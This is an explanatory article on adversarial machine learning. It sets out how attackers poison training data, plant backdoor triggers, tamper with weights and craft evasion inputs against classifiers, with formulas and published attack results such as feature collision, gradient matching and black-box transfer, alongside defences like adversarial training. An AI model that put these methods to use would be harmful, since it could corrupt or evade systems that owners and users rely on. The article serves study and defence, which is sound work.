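# Tampering with training data and model weights to cause misclassification, and how to prevent it

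## How a classifier is trained and where an outsider can interfere

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail. A training program, not a person, derives the sorting rule from examples. Anyone who can alter the examples, the finished model or the inputs therefore has a way to make the classifier err. Researchers call the study of such interference adversarial machine learning.

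### Weights, loss and the decision boundary

Training starts from a training set of n labelled examples. Each example pairs an input x with a label y that names its class. The model holds a list of numbers θ, its weights, which determine its answer to every possible input; a simple filter may have a few thousand weights and a large image network many millions. A loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly the model with weights θ does on a single example. The loss is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training is the search for the weights that make the average loss over the training set as small as possible:

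$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

For most models, no formula directly gives the weights that minimize the loss. The training program instead starts with arbitrary weights, calculates which small change to each would lower the loss, makes those changes and repeats, often millions of times.

Every example counts equally in that sum, with a share of 1/n, regardless of who supplied it or why. An attacker can exploit this through data poisoning, which means adding or changing training examples so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. The added or changed examples are called poisoned examples, and their share of the whole training set is the poisoning rate.

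A trained classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more per class. The decision boundary is the line or surface where the answer changes from one class to another. An attacker can cause a misclassification by shifting the boundary so that an input falls on the wrong side, or by altering the input enough to cross it.

In a very small example, every input is a single number. Class A has ten training points that average 0, class B has ten that average 10, and the classifier assigns an input to the class with the nearer average. The weights θ are the two averages. The loss on a training point is its squared distance from the stored average of its own class. The mean of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them, so training consists of computing the two means. The boundary lies halfway between them, at 5. An item at 7 is 3 away from B's average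 and 7 away from A's, so the classifier assigns it to B, which is correct if the item belongs to B. An attacker who wants it assigned to A has to move the boundary above 7 or the item below 5.

### From collection to use

Building a real model involves more parties than this. At the collection stage, developers gather much of their training data from public websites, so anyone who controls a page there can contribute examples without touching the developer's own machines. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in March 2025, that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training.

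A labeller can attach the wrong class to an untampered input. Often the person who supplies an input does not control its label. Malware classifiers are the standard example. An attacker can submit a program file to a platform that collects suspicious files, but antivirus signatures or some other outside method then determine the label.

Training depends on software libraries that strangers maintain, and sometimes on a cloud company that does the whole job. In federated learning, many participants train one model together by sending weight updates to a central server, so any of them can send a malicious update. Many organisations adapt a model that a supplier has already trained to their own task, and that supplier could have altered the weights or secretly added code.

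During storage and operation, the weights are held as bits in the memory of a server that may also run other customers' programs. Another customer can attempt a rowhammer attack, in which a program without special privileges exploits electrical disturbance between neighbouring memory cells. Vassilev and colleagues describe rowhammer as a way to infer secrets from memory, but the same disturbance can also flip stored bits, possibly including bits in the weights.

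Last comes the user, who chooses the inputs. Users also become a source of training data wherever the operator retrains on whatever arrives, and the documented incidents cluster there. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, because it takes some control over training. The cases they do list involve systems that kept learning after release. Around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family so that the service would misclassify the family. (Their remaining case, Microsoft's Tay, was a chatbot and not a classifier.)

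Researchers had worked out attacks on retraining a decade earlier. The first known poisoning attack, by NIST's account, dates from 2006 and targeted Polygraph, a system that learned patterns for recognising internet worms, called signatures, from a pool of suspicious network traffic. Polygraph's designers had reported that it still worked when 80% of the pool was noise. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) considered a worm that sends a decoy with each copy of itself, similar except for the bytes the worm needs, and found that a pool with 50% of this deliberate noise could prevent useful signatures. Better labelling would keep the decoys out, but it would not stop the attack in *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006), in which every training sample is correctly labelled. The worm includes irrelevant byte patterns,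 the learner builds them into the signature, and later copies of the worm omit them and evade detection. In the paper's model of a million vulnerable machines, a worm that Polygraph would otherwise have stopped at about 0.5% of them reached 33%, even assuming that each new signature reached all defenders instantly. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) described an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes using spam stuffed with ordinary English words. With an initial training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack messages were enough that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter on.

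The way SpamBayes scores words explains how so few attack messages can have such a large effect. It gives each word a raw score of s/(s + h), where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. Take 5,000 messages of each kind and a word that occurs in 50 legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. After 101 attack messages containing the word and labeled spam are added, s is about 2% and h is still 1%, so the score rises to 0.66. The same attack raises the score of a word found in 2,000 legitimate messages and no spam to only 0.05. Rare words are thus the easiest to corrupt, though *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) points out that they are also the least likely to appear in the next email. Describing the attack as 1% of the training messages somewhat understates its size, because the attack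 messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the entire original training set.

### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

Whether a defence works depends on the attacker. A training method that tolerates 100 poisoned examples does not protect a model from someone who can overwrite its weights. Security researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

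An attacker may want to cause so many errors overall that the owner gives up on the classifier, to have particular items misclassified while everything else works as before, or to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes the model misclassify any input containing a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. Vassilev and colleagues group the first goal under availability breakdown and the other two under integrity violation. Their remaining category, privacy compromise, matters to misclassification mainly because an attacker who extracts a model's weights can then prepare stronger attacks on it.

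Older papers use these labels differently. Huang and colleagues call it an integrity violation when a filter lets harmful items through and an availability violation when it blocks harmless ones. Nelson and colleagues also tried to make a filter hide a specific message from its recipient, such as a rival's bid for a contract. That is a targeted availability attack under the older scheme, but under NIST's definitions it looks like targeted poisoning, which is an integrity violation.

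Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attackers' capabilities as control of the training data, of the model's weights, of the source code and of the inputs at the time of use, plus query access, the ability to submit inputs and read the answers. They also list "label limit" as a capability, although it is a restriction: the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels. Poisoning under that restriction, where every poisoned example carries a label that looks correct, is called a clean-label attack. The table shows what each main type of attack requires; a dash marks a capability the attack does not need.

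| Attack | Aim | Training data | Labels | Weights | Source code | Inputs at use | Query access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | General degradation | Yes | Yes, except in clean-label form | – | – | – | – |
| Targeted poisoning | Chosen items misclassified | Yes | Usually not | – | – | – | – |
| Backdoor poisoning | Inputs with the trigger misclassified | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
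| Clean-label backdoor | Inputs with the trigger misclassified | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Backdoor through code | Inputs with the trigger misclassified | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Model tampering | Any of the above | – | – | Yes | – | Only for a backdoor | – |
| White-box evasion | Altered inputs misclassified | – | – | – (but knows them) | – | Yes | – |
| Black-box evasion | Altered inputs misclassified | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |

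Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, including the training data, architecture and weights. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption but defend it as a test against the worst case. They also class adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they must defeat, as white-box. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system and can at most send it queries. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. For example, they may know the architecture but not the weights, or they may have data similar to the training data and use it to train a surrogate, a stand-in model on which to prepare the attack.

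Some attacks are hard to place on the scale. Vassilev and colleagues class the 2008 spam attack as white-box, but the weakest attacker in Nelson and colleagues' experiments could make the filter useless knowing only the language of the victim's email. An attacker needed only a dictionary to carry out the attack, although devising it required understanding how SpamBayes scores words. Knowledge mattered more when the attacker wanted to block a particular message. With 300 attack emails aimed at an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who could guess 30% of the words in the target message changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets, though the test covered only 20 targets.

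### When the attacker acts, and on what

Data poisoning changes the training examples, before or during training. Model tampering changes the model's weights, its structure or the code that produces them, either during training or afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning and group it with attacks on the training stage, but a supplier or a co-tenant on shared hardware can also do it to a model that was trained without interference. Evasion changes only the input, while the model is in use.

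In the two-average classifier, a poisoner adds training points, and the training program correctly computes a misleading average. A tamperer replaces the stored average of 10 with another number and leaves the twenty training points unchanged. An evader leaves both averages and the boundary at 5 alone and alters the item until it measures less than 5. An audit of only the training points might catch the poisoner but could not catch the other two. A backdoor attack involves both the model and the input, since the attacker has to plant the behaviour in the model first and present the trigger later.

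### Two measures, and what a clean test misses

Experiments on these attacks usually report clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of untampered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. To measure it for a backdoor, the experimenter takes test inputs from outside the attacker's chosen class, adds the trigger to each and counts how many the model assigns to that class. An untampered model will also assign a few of these inputs to that class, so the success rate is most informative when compared with the rate for an untampered model.

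General degradation lowers accuracy on clean data almost by definition, and Vassilev and colleagues say that routine performance monitoring usually detects it. This assumes that the attacker has not also tampered with the test data. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because the test set will probably not contain the few items the attacker cares about.

A backdoor can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. If the trigger occurs by chance in one of every 10,000 ordinary inputs, and the backdoor works every time and has no other effect, the attack success rate is 100%, while clean accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, for example from 95% to 94.99%. That drop is too small to detect on a test set of 10,000 inputs, where a score of 95% varies by about 0.2 points by chance. Attackers have good reason to choose a rare trigger, because a common one would cause errors in normal use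 and draw attention. The researcher who planted the trigger can measure the attack success rate directly, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot, and testing the model on more clean data will not help much.

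## What an attacker gains from knowing the data or the model

An attacker can use knowledge of the training data or weights without tampering with either. The main use is evasion, which means altering an input so that the classifier mislabels it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The alteration usually has to be small, because a person should still see a stop sign and a malicious program still has to run. An image with thousands of pixels has too many possible small alterations to try one by one, but an attacker who knows the weights can use them to calculate which one to make.

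### How small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and decides by the sign of the resulting score, w·x + b. Suppose the attacker may move each feature by at most ε. Raising a feature with a positive weight raises the score, and so does lowering a feature with a negative weight. The largest possible shift therefore comes from moving every feature by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

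$$\max_{|\eta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

With 1,000 features, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the score shifts by 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 1.0. An input that scored −0.8 now scores 0.2 and changes class, though no feature moved by more than 0.1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the shift grows with the number of features, even when the limit on the change to each feature stays the same. Inputs with many features, such as images, are therefore the most exposed.

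An attacker who does not know the weights can do very little with the same allowance. If every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker moves each feature up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.03. An attacker who knows the sign of every weight gets a shift of 1, about 30 times as large, and one who has 75% of the signs right gets 0.5.

A neural network has no single weight per feature, but anyone who has its weights can calculate the gradient of its loss for a given input. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per feature, that measure how fast the loss rises as that feature increases. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and moves every feature of the input by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method and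 tried it on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate misclassified 99% of the altered images. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits. On a photograph, a change of about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record altered the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time.

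Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers, but later evidence makes this doubtful. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and if the explanation were right, an input and its altered version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie on different pieces, and that moving in the gradient-sign direction crosses more pieces than moving in a random direction. This is evidence against the explanation, but the attack is no less effective, because the loss can still rise steadily across many pieces.

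Newer methods take many small gradient steps and pull the input back inside the limit after each one. Outside images, it is often hard to find a change that the application permits. Vassilev and colleagues describe work on network intrusion and phishing detectors in which image attack methods produced impossible inputs, because the features of real network traffic constrain one another.

### Attacks prepared on a surrogate

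An attacker without the weights can train a surrogate model, calculate gradients on it, and use the resulting inputs against the real target. Attacks often transfer, meaning that inputs prepared against one model also fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a group of twelve networks that classified digits jointly. An attack on one network gave the whole group an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for an attack on all twelve. They argue that models trained for the same task learn similar weights because each picks up the same regularities in the data. In another test, when a linear classifier and a neural network both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

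Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker needs little knowledge of a model or its training data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, a company that automatically trained classifiers for customers. The resulting model was 94.97% accurate, and they could query it but not see its weights or design. To simulate an attack, they collected 150 other digits, asked the model to label them and trained a substitute on the answers. They then generated new images by changing the existing ones in the directions to which the substitute was most sensitive, had the target label those too, and retrained the substitute, for six rounds in all. The MetaMind model misclassified 84.24% of images altered to fool the substitute, with an alteration size of ε = 0.3. When the researchers started instead from 100 digits they had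 drawn on a laptop trackpad, it misclassified 78.72%, although that substitute classified only 67% of ordinary digits correctly. Using a linear substitute built with 800 queries, they got a model trained by Amazon's service to misclassify 96.19% of altered images and one trained by Google's to misclassify 88.94%.

The researchers had commissioned these digit classifiers for the purpose, and the rates depend heavily on the size of the change. When Papernot and colleagues attacked a model they had trained locally, the transfer rate rose from 22.35% at ε = 0.25 to 85.22% at ε = 0.5. The figures show that transfer works on real services, but they don't reliably indicate how often it would succeed against a current image classifier.

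Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what the success of a transferred attack depends on. Write ∇ℓ for the target's gradient at the input and α for the angle between that gradient and the surrogate's. If the attacker may change the input by a total distance of ε, and the loss is roughly linear over that distance, the attack raises the target's loss by

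$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla \ell \rVert \cos \alpha$$

An attacker who knows the target's weights has α = 0 and gets the full ε‖∇ℓ‖. An attacker using a surrogate whose gradient points 60 degrees away gets half of that, just as the attacker with 75% of the signs right got half the maximum shift. The size of the target's gradient sets the maximum whatever surrogate the attacker uses. The result also depends on how much the surrogate's loss varies when its training data changes, because if it varies a lot, the attacker may be exploiting a quirk of the surrogate that the target does not share.

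Demontis and colleagues ran experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. For the digits, where the task was to tell 8s from 9s, they trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, never queried the target, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. They used six kinds of classifier, each in a simpler and a more complex version. Within each kind that they could attack directly by gradient, the simpler version had smaller gradients and was less vulnerable. Simpler models also typically made better surrogates, because their loss was more stable. An attacker with similar data therefore does not need to match the target's complexity, and may do better with a simpler surrogate.

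### Why knowledge makes poisoning cheaper

The same knowledge helps an attacker who can add training examples. The most damaging poisoned example x′, with label y, is the one that leaves the retrained model with the greatest loss L on clean data:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(D_{\text{clean}}, \theta^{*}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} L(D_{\text{train}} \cup \{(x', y)\}, \theta)$$

Optimizing a poisoned training point x′ is harder than optimizing an evasion input, because each change to x′ also changes the weights θ* that training would produce. The attacker needs the training data and the learning method to solve this problem exactly. Without them, the attacker can solve it for a surrogate model and submit the resulting point to the real training set. Demontis and colleagues found that the same factors determined whether poisoning and evasion attacks transferred from the surrogate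 to the target model.

An attacker who knows the data or the model needs fewer poisoned examples. Vassilev and colleagues note that mislabeling examples requires almost no knowledge but may take a large share of the training set, whereas calculated poisoning may require white-box access. Huang and colleagues report that an attacker on the SpamBayes filter with a better idea of which words people use in email could fill the attack emails with a shorter list of words, instead of the whole dictionary, and do at least as much damage.

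They also describe attacks on a system that learned normal traffic patterns on a backbone network and flagged departures from them. The attacker added junk traffic during the training week so that a later flood would pass as normal. An attacker who could see the traffic at only one entry point raised the share of floods that went undetected from 3.67% to 28%, while increasing average traffic on the links by 10%. Huang and colleagues compared this attacker with one who knew nothing about the traffic and one who knew all of it, including future traffic. No real attacker could know that much, but the case puts an upper limit on how much knowledge of the traffic can help an attacker.

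Most real attackers will know some things and not others, and the label "grey-box" is too broad to describe them. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu et al., 2018) proposes describing an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL: knowledge of the features, knowledge of the learning algorithm, knowledge of the training examples (instances), and the ability to change features (leverage). A malware author might know the algorithm and have programs similar to the training examples, but be unable to change the features that matter most. The paper also introduces StingRay, a targeted poisoning attack designed to get past existing defences, and reports that it was practical on four classification tasks with three kinds of classifier. Varying the four dimensions helped identify characteristics that might make a system more resistant.

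### Secrecy as a defence

There is some evidence that an owner can weaken attacks by keeping details of the model secret. When Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with changes of size ε = 0.4, a substitute with the same architecture as the target achieved 75.74% transfer, and eight substitutes with other architectures achieved between 43.48% and 65.95%. The researchers call the effect of architecture limited, and in a further test the other architectures reached 72% to 80% as the changes grew larger. Still, at a given size of change, guessing the wrong architecture could considerably reduce the attacker's success rate.

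Huang and colleagues start from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, and advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. Features are somewhat easier to hide, although many tasks use standard ones and an attacker can often approximate the rest. It is most reasonable to assume that the training data is secret, since organisations often protect user data for other reasons. That assumption fails when the data comes from a public dataset, because anyone can download it and train a surrogate model on it. Similarly, when an owner adapts a published model, the attacker can obtain the original weights.

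In model extraction, an attacker copies a model's behaviour by submitting inputs and recording the answers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) treats this both as theft of the model and as a step towards further attacks, including adversarial inputs and the recovery of training data. A copy does not have to be accurate enough to sell to be useful for preparing attacks, as the 67% substitute showed. Papernot and colleagues used only the labels, so hiding the model's confidence scores does not prevent extraction. They add that attackers can spread queries over several accounts, which makes them hard to detect. Vassilev and colleagues mention a team of researchers that evaded ProofPoint's commercial email protection after training a shadow model of it. Other methods need no copy and search for a misclassified input by querying the target itself, typically with fewer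 than 1,000 queries. Limiting queries is worthwhile because it makes all of these attacks slower and more expensive, but it does not remove the weakness.

Many real evasion attacks do not seem to require knowledge of the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring instead of calculated changes, and keeping the weights secret offers little protection against edits such as blurring a logo.

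A subtler form of secrecy, called gradient masking, is to publish the model but make its gradients useless. It fails because the decision boundary stays roughly where it was. Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks the gradients near the training examples. Fast gradient attacks calculated on the protected model failed, but those calculated on an unprotected substitute succeeded against it at every defence strength they tried.

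Such defences looked good because their designers tested them against attackers who did not know about them or did not respond to them. They have often failed against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences with attacks adapted to each. Vassilev and colleagues therefore want evaluations of new defences to include adaptive attacks. An owner who keeps the weights secret can still test the model as if an attacker had them.

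### Adversarial training

The main reply to evasion is to train on the attacks. In adversarial training, the training program alters each example so as to raise the loss, keeps the correct label, and adjusts the weights to get the altered example right. In the form that later work made standard, the program looks for the weights that do best against the worst permitted change δ:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

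The program has to generate new attacks throughout training because each update to the weights changes which alterations are most harmful. Random noise can't replace these attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly altered digits, the error rate under attack stayed between 86% and 91%. Adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked digits lowered it from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

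Papernot and colleagues varied the size of the change used in training a digit classifier, then compared an attack calculated on the classifier itself with one transferred from a substitute model.

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Success, calculated on the classifier | Success, transferred from a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
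| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the first two rows, the attacker who knew less did better. Full knowledge cannot be a handicap, since an attacker who has the weights can also train a substitute. The low figures for the direct attack reflect the weakness of one attack method against masked gradients, and anyone who had run only that test would have overrated the defence. Training with ε = 0.3 worked much better against changes of the same size, but protection weakened against larger ones.

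Adversarial training that prepares each attack with ten gradient steps requires about eleven times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training. It also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen the opposite on MNIST, where the error rate on ordinary digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, but that result has not proved typical.

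As of March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues listed three classes of defence that had held up against strong attacks: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. For some inputs, this yields a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the result. Formal verification can prove properties of the network itself, but it takes too much computation for large networks. All three defences lose some accuracy or need more computation, and Vassilev and colleagues consider it an open problem to design a classifier that resists evasion without losing accuracy.

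## Poisoning the training data without a trigger

The two-average classifier has ten training points per class, averages of 0 for A and 10 for B, and a boundary at 5. An attacker who wants the B item at 7 assigned to A can add two points at 30 labelled A. The twelve A points now average 5, which moves the boundary to 7.5 and puts the item in A. One such point would not be enough, because it would raise A's average only to about 2.7 and the boundary to about 6.4, leaving the item in B.

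The trained classifier assigns the poisoned points to B, since 30 is 20 away from B's average and 25 away from A's. The attack still works because the points only need to shift an average, and the classifier doesn't have to learn their labels. As a side effect, the classifier now also assigns all other B items between 5 and 7.5 to A.

The number of poisoned points the attacker needs depends on which values the owner accepts. A single point at 45 would be enough. If the owner rejects anything above 10, the attacker needs seven points at 10, which are typical B items with the wrong label. That is seven out of 27 points, compared with two out of 22.

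### Label flipping

Those seven points are an example of label flipping, in which the attacker gives ordinary inputs the wrong labels without changing the inputs. Label flipping requires no calculation, so it is a useful baseline for other attacks.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured its effect when the attacker picks the examples and the wrong labels at random. They used 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from MNIST, and the same numbers from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small images of clothing. They tested two linear classifiers, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), and a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

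| Dataset | Classifier | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% |
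| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% |

No classifier lost more than about 7 percentage points of accuracy, even with 1,600 wrong labels. Random label flips are spread across all the classes, so their effects partly cancel, as the effects of random input changes do in evasion attacks. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so differences of less than a point mean little. They warn against concluding that random forests resist poisoning in general.

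An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more damage. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a method by Xiao and Eckert that searches for the set of flips that maximises an SVM's error. But to choose well, the attacker has to predict the result of training on the altered data.

### A problem inside a problem

Let D be the clean training set of n examples, D_p the attacker's m poisoned examples, and G a measure of how well a trained model serves the attacker. The attacker has to solve

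$$\max_{D_p} \; G\big(\hat{\theta}(D_p)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat{\theta}(D_p) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n+m} \sum_{(x,y) \in D \cup D_p} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, because one optimisation contains another. The attacker chooses the data in the outer problem, and the owner's training program solves the inner one. If the attacker wants to make the model worse in general, G is the loss on clean data, as in the one-point version in the previous section. If the attacker wants the model to give a single item t the wrong class y′, G is −ℓ(θ; t, y′), which is largest when the model confidently assigns y′ to t.

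This is easy for the two-average classifier because a formula gives its trained weights. For a neural network, the attacker would have to retrain after every small change to a poisoned example, or trace the effect of that change through every step of training. Tracing gives exact gradients but requires too much computation for large networks.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used a shortcut that SVMs allow. An SVM places its boundary so as to leave a wide gap between the two classes, and it penalises training points that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. If one training point moves slightly, the solution usually shifts smoothly, and a formula gives the shift. The attacker can therefore calculate which way to move a poisoned point x_c so as to raise

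$$L(x_c) = \sum_{k} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\big)$$

where f is the score of the SVM trained with x_c included, the x_k are held-out examples, and each label y_k is +1 or −1. An example adds to the sum if the SVM gets it wrong or only narrowly right. The attack starts from a copy of an ordinary example with its label flipped, moves it a small step, updates the SVM, and repeats until the loss stops rising.

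Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of MNIST digits, with 100 training images for each pair. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began with a plain label flip, which did much less damage than the finished image. A poisoned 7 labelled as a 1 ended up looking somewhat like a 1, with the lower part of its stroke straightened.

These runs are individual examples, and the training set had only 100 images. In repeated trials, the error rose steadily as more poisoned images were added, but it varied a great deal between trials. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the training data, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic, and controls the label, which they call an important practical limitation.

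Early attempts to extend the approach to neural networks worked so poorly that some researchers thought these networks were more resilient to poisoning than other models. *MetaPoison* (2020) approximated the bilevel problem by looking only a few training steps ahead instead of following the whole training run. It was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch (from random starting weights). But it needed a lot of computation, which *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) put at the equivalent of almost 8,900 passes through the training data (one pass is a small part of an ordinary training run).

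### Feature collision

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) motivates clean-label attacks with the example of a retailer who wants an organisation's spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit the competitor's messages, which rules out evasion, but can send emails to people in the organisation. Some of those emails may end up in the filter's training data with correct labels.

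Their attack uses the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for an input just before its final decision. Write f(x) for that list. The attacker picks a target t, the item to be misclassified, and a base b, an ordinary example of the class that t should be mistaken for. The poisoned example p is the solution of

$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

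The first term pulls the internal representation of p towards the target's. The second keeps the image close to b, so that a person still labels it as b's class, and β sets the balance between the two. An image can therefore look like a dog to a person while the network represents it almost exactly as it represents a particular fish. When the owner trains on this image with the correct label "dog", the decision boundary shifts to put the image among the dogs, and the network then classifies the nearby fish as a dog too.

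The attack works best on transfer learning, in which the owner takes a network that someone else has trained and trains only its last layer on a new task. Shafahi and colleagues did this with an image network and 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poisoned image, which made up less than 0.06% of the training data. It succeeded every time, and accuracy on other images fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. They acknowledge that a 100% success rate should not be expected in general. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example, including the poisoned one.

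A single poisoned image no longer worked when all the layers were retrained. The early layers changed until the network represented the poisoned dog as a dog again, while the target stayed with its own class. A stronger attack used 50 poisoned images made from 50 different bases, each blended with a faint copy of the target at 30% opacity. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials, with about 0.1% of the training data poisoned. In another test, which aimed to make the network classify aeroplanes as frogs, the attack succeeded on 53% of random targets and on 70% of those the network had previously classified with the least confidence. Training in these tests began from weights already fitted to CIFAR-10, which is easier for the attacker than training from scratch.

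All this assumes that the attacker knows the network that computes f. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) extends the attack to networks the attacker cannot see. It surrounds the target with several poisoned examples instead of placing one on top of it. Any linear boundary that puts all the surrounding points in one class must put the target in that class too. The target therefore doesn't have to be very close to any of them in the unknown network, as long as it still lies between them.

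### Gradient matching

Feature collision relies on an internal representation that changes little during training. Geiping and colleagues designed an attack without that requirement, which works by influencing the training steps. If attackers could insert the target into the training set with the wrong label, each ordinary training step on it would push the weights towards giving the target that label. A clean-label attacker can't do that, but can alter other images so that they push the weights in the same direction.

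One training step moves the weights by a small distance η against the gradient g of the training loss. Let g_adv be the gradient, also with respect to the weights, of the loss on the target with the attacker's label. The step then changes the attacker's loss by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{adv}} \approx -\eta \, \lVert g_{\text{adv}} \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert \cos \varphi$$

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. While the cosine is positive and the steps are small enough, the owner's own training lowers the attacker's loss. The attack therefore alters P images x_i, which already belong to the class the attacker wants, by changes Δ_i that minimise

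$$1 - \cos\!\Big( \nabla_\theta \, \ell(\theta; t, y'), \; \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta \, \ell(\theta; x_i + \Delta_i, y_i) \Big), \qquad |\Delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The weights θ come from a single network trained on clean data and stay fixed throughout. The attack therefore takes little compute, because the attacker only has to process the poisoned images and never retrains the network. Fixing the weights also weakens the theory. Geiping and colleagues prove that training will drive the model towards a point where the attacker's loss stops falling, but only if the gradients stay aligned throughout training, and the attacker aligns them at just one set of weights. In their experiments, the alignment stayed positive on average during training on poisoned data.

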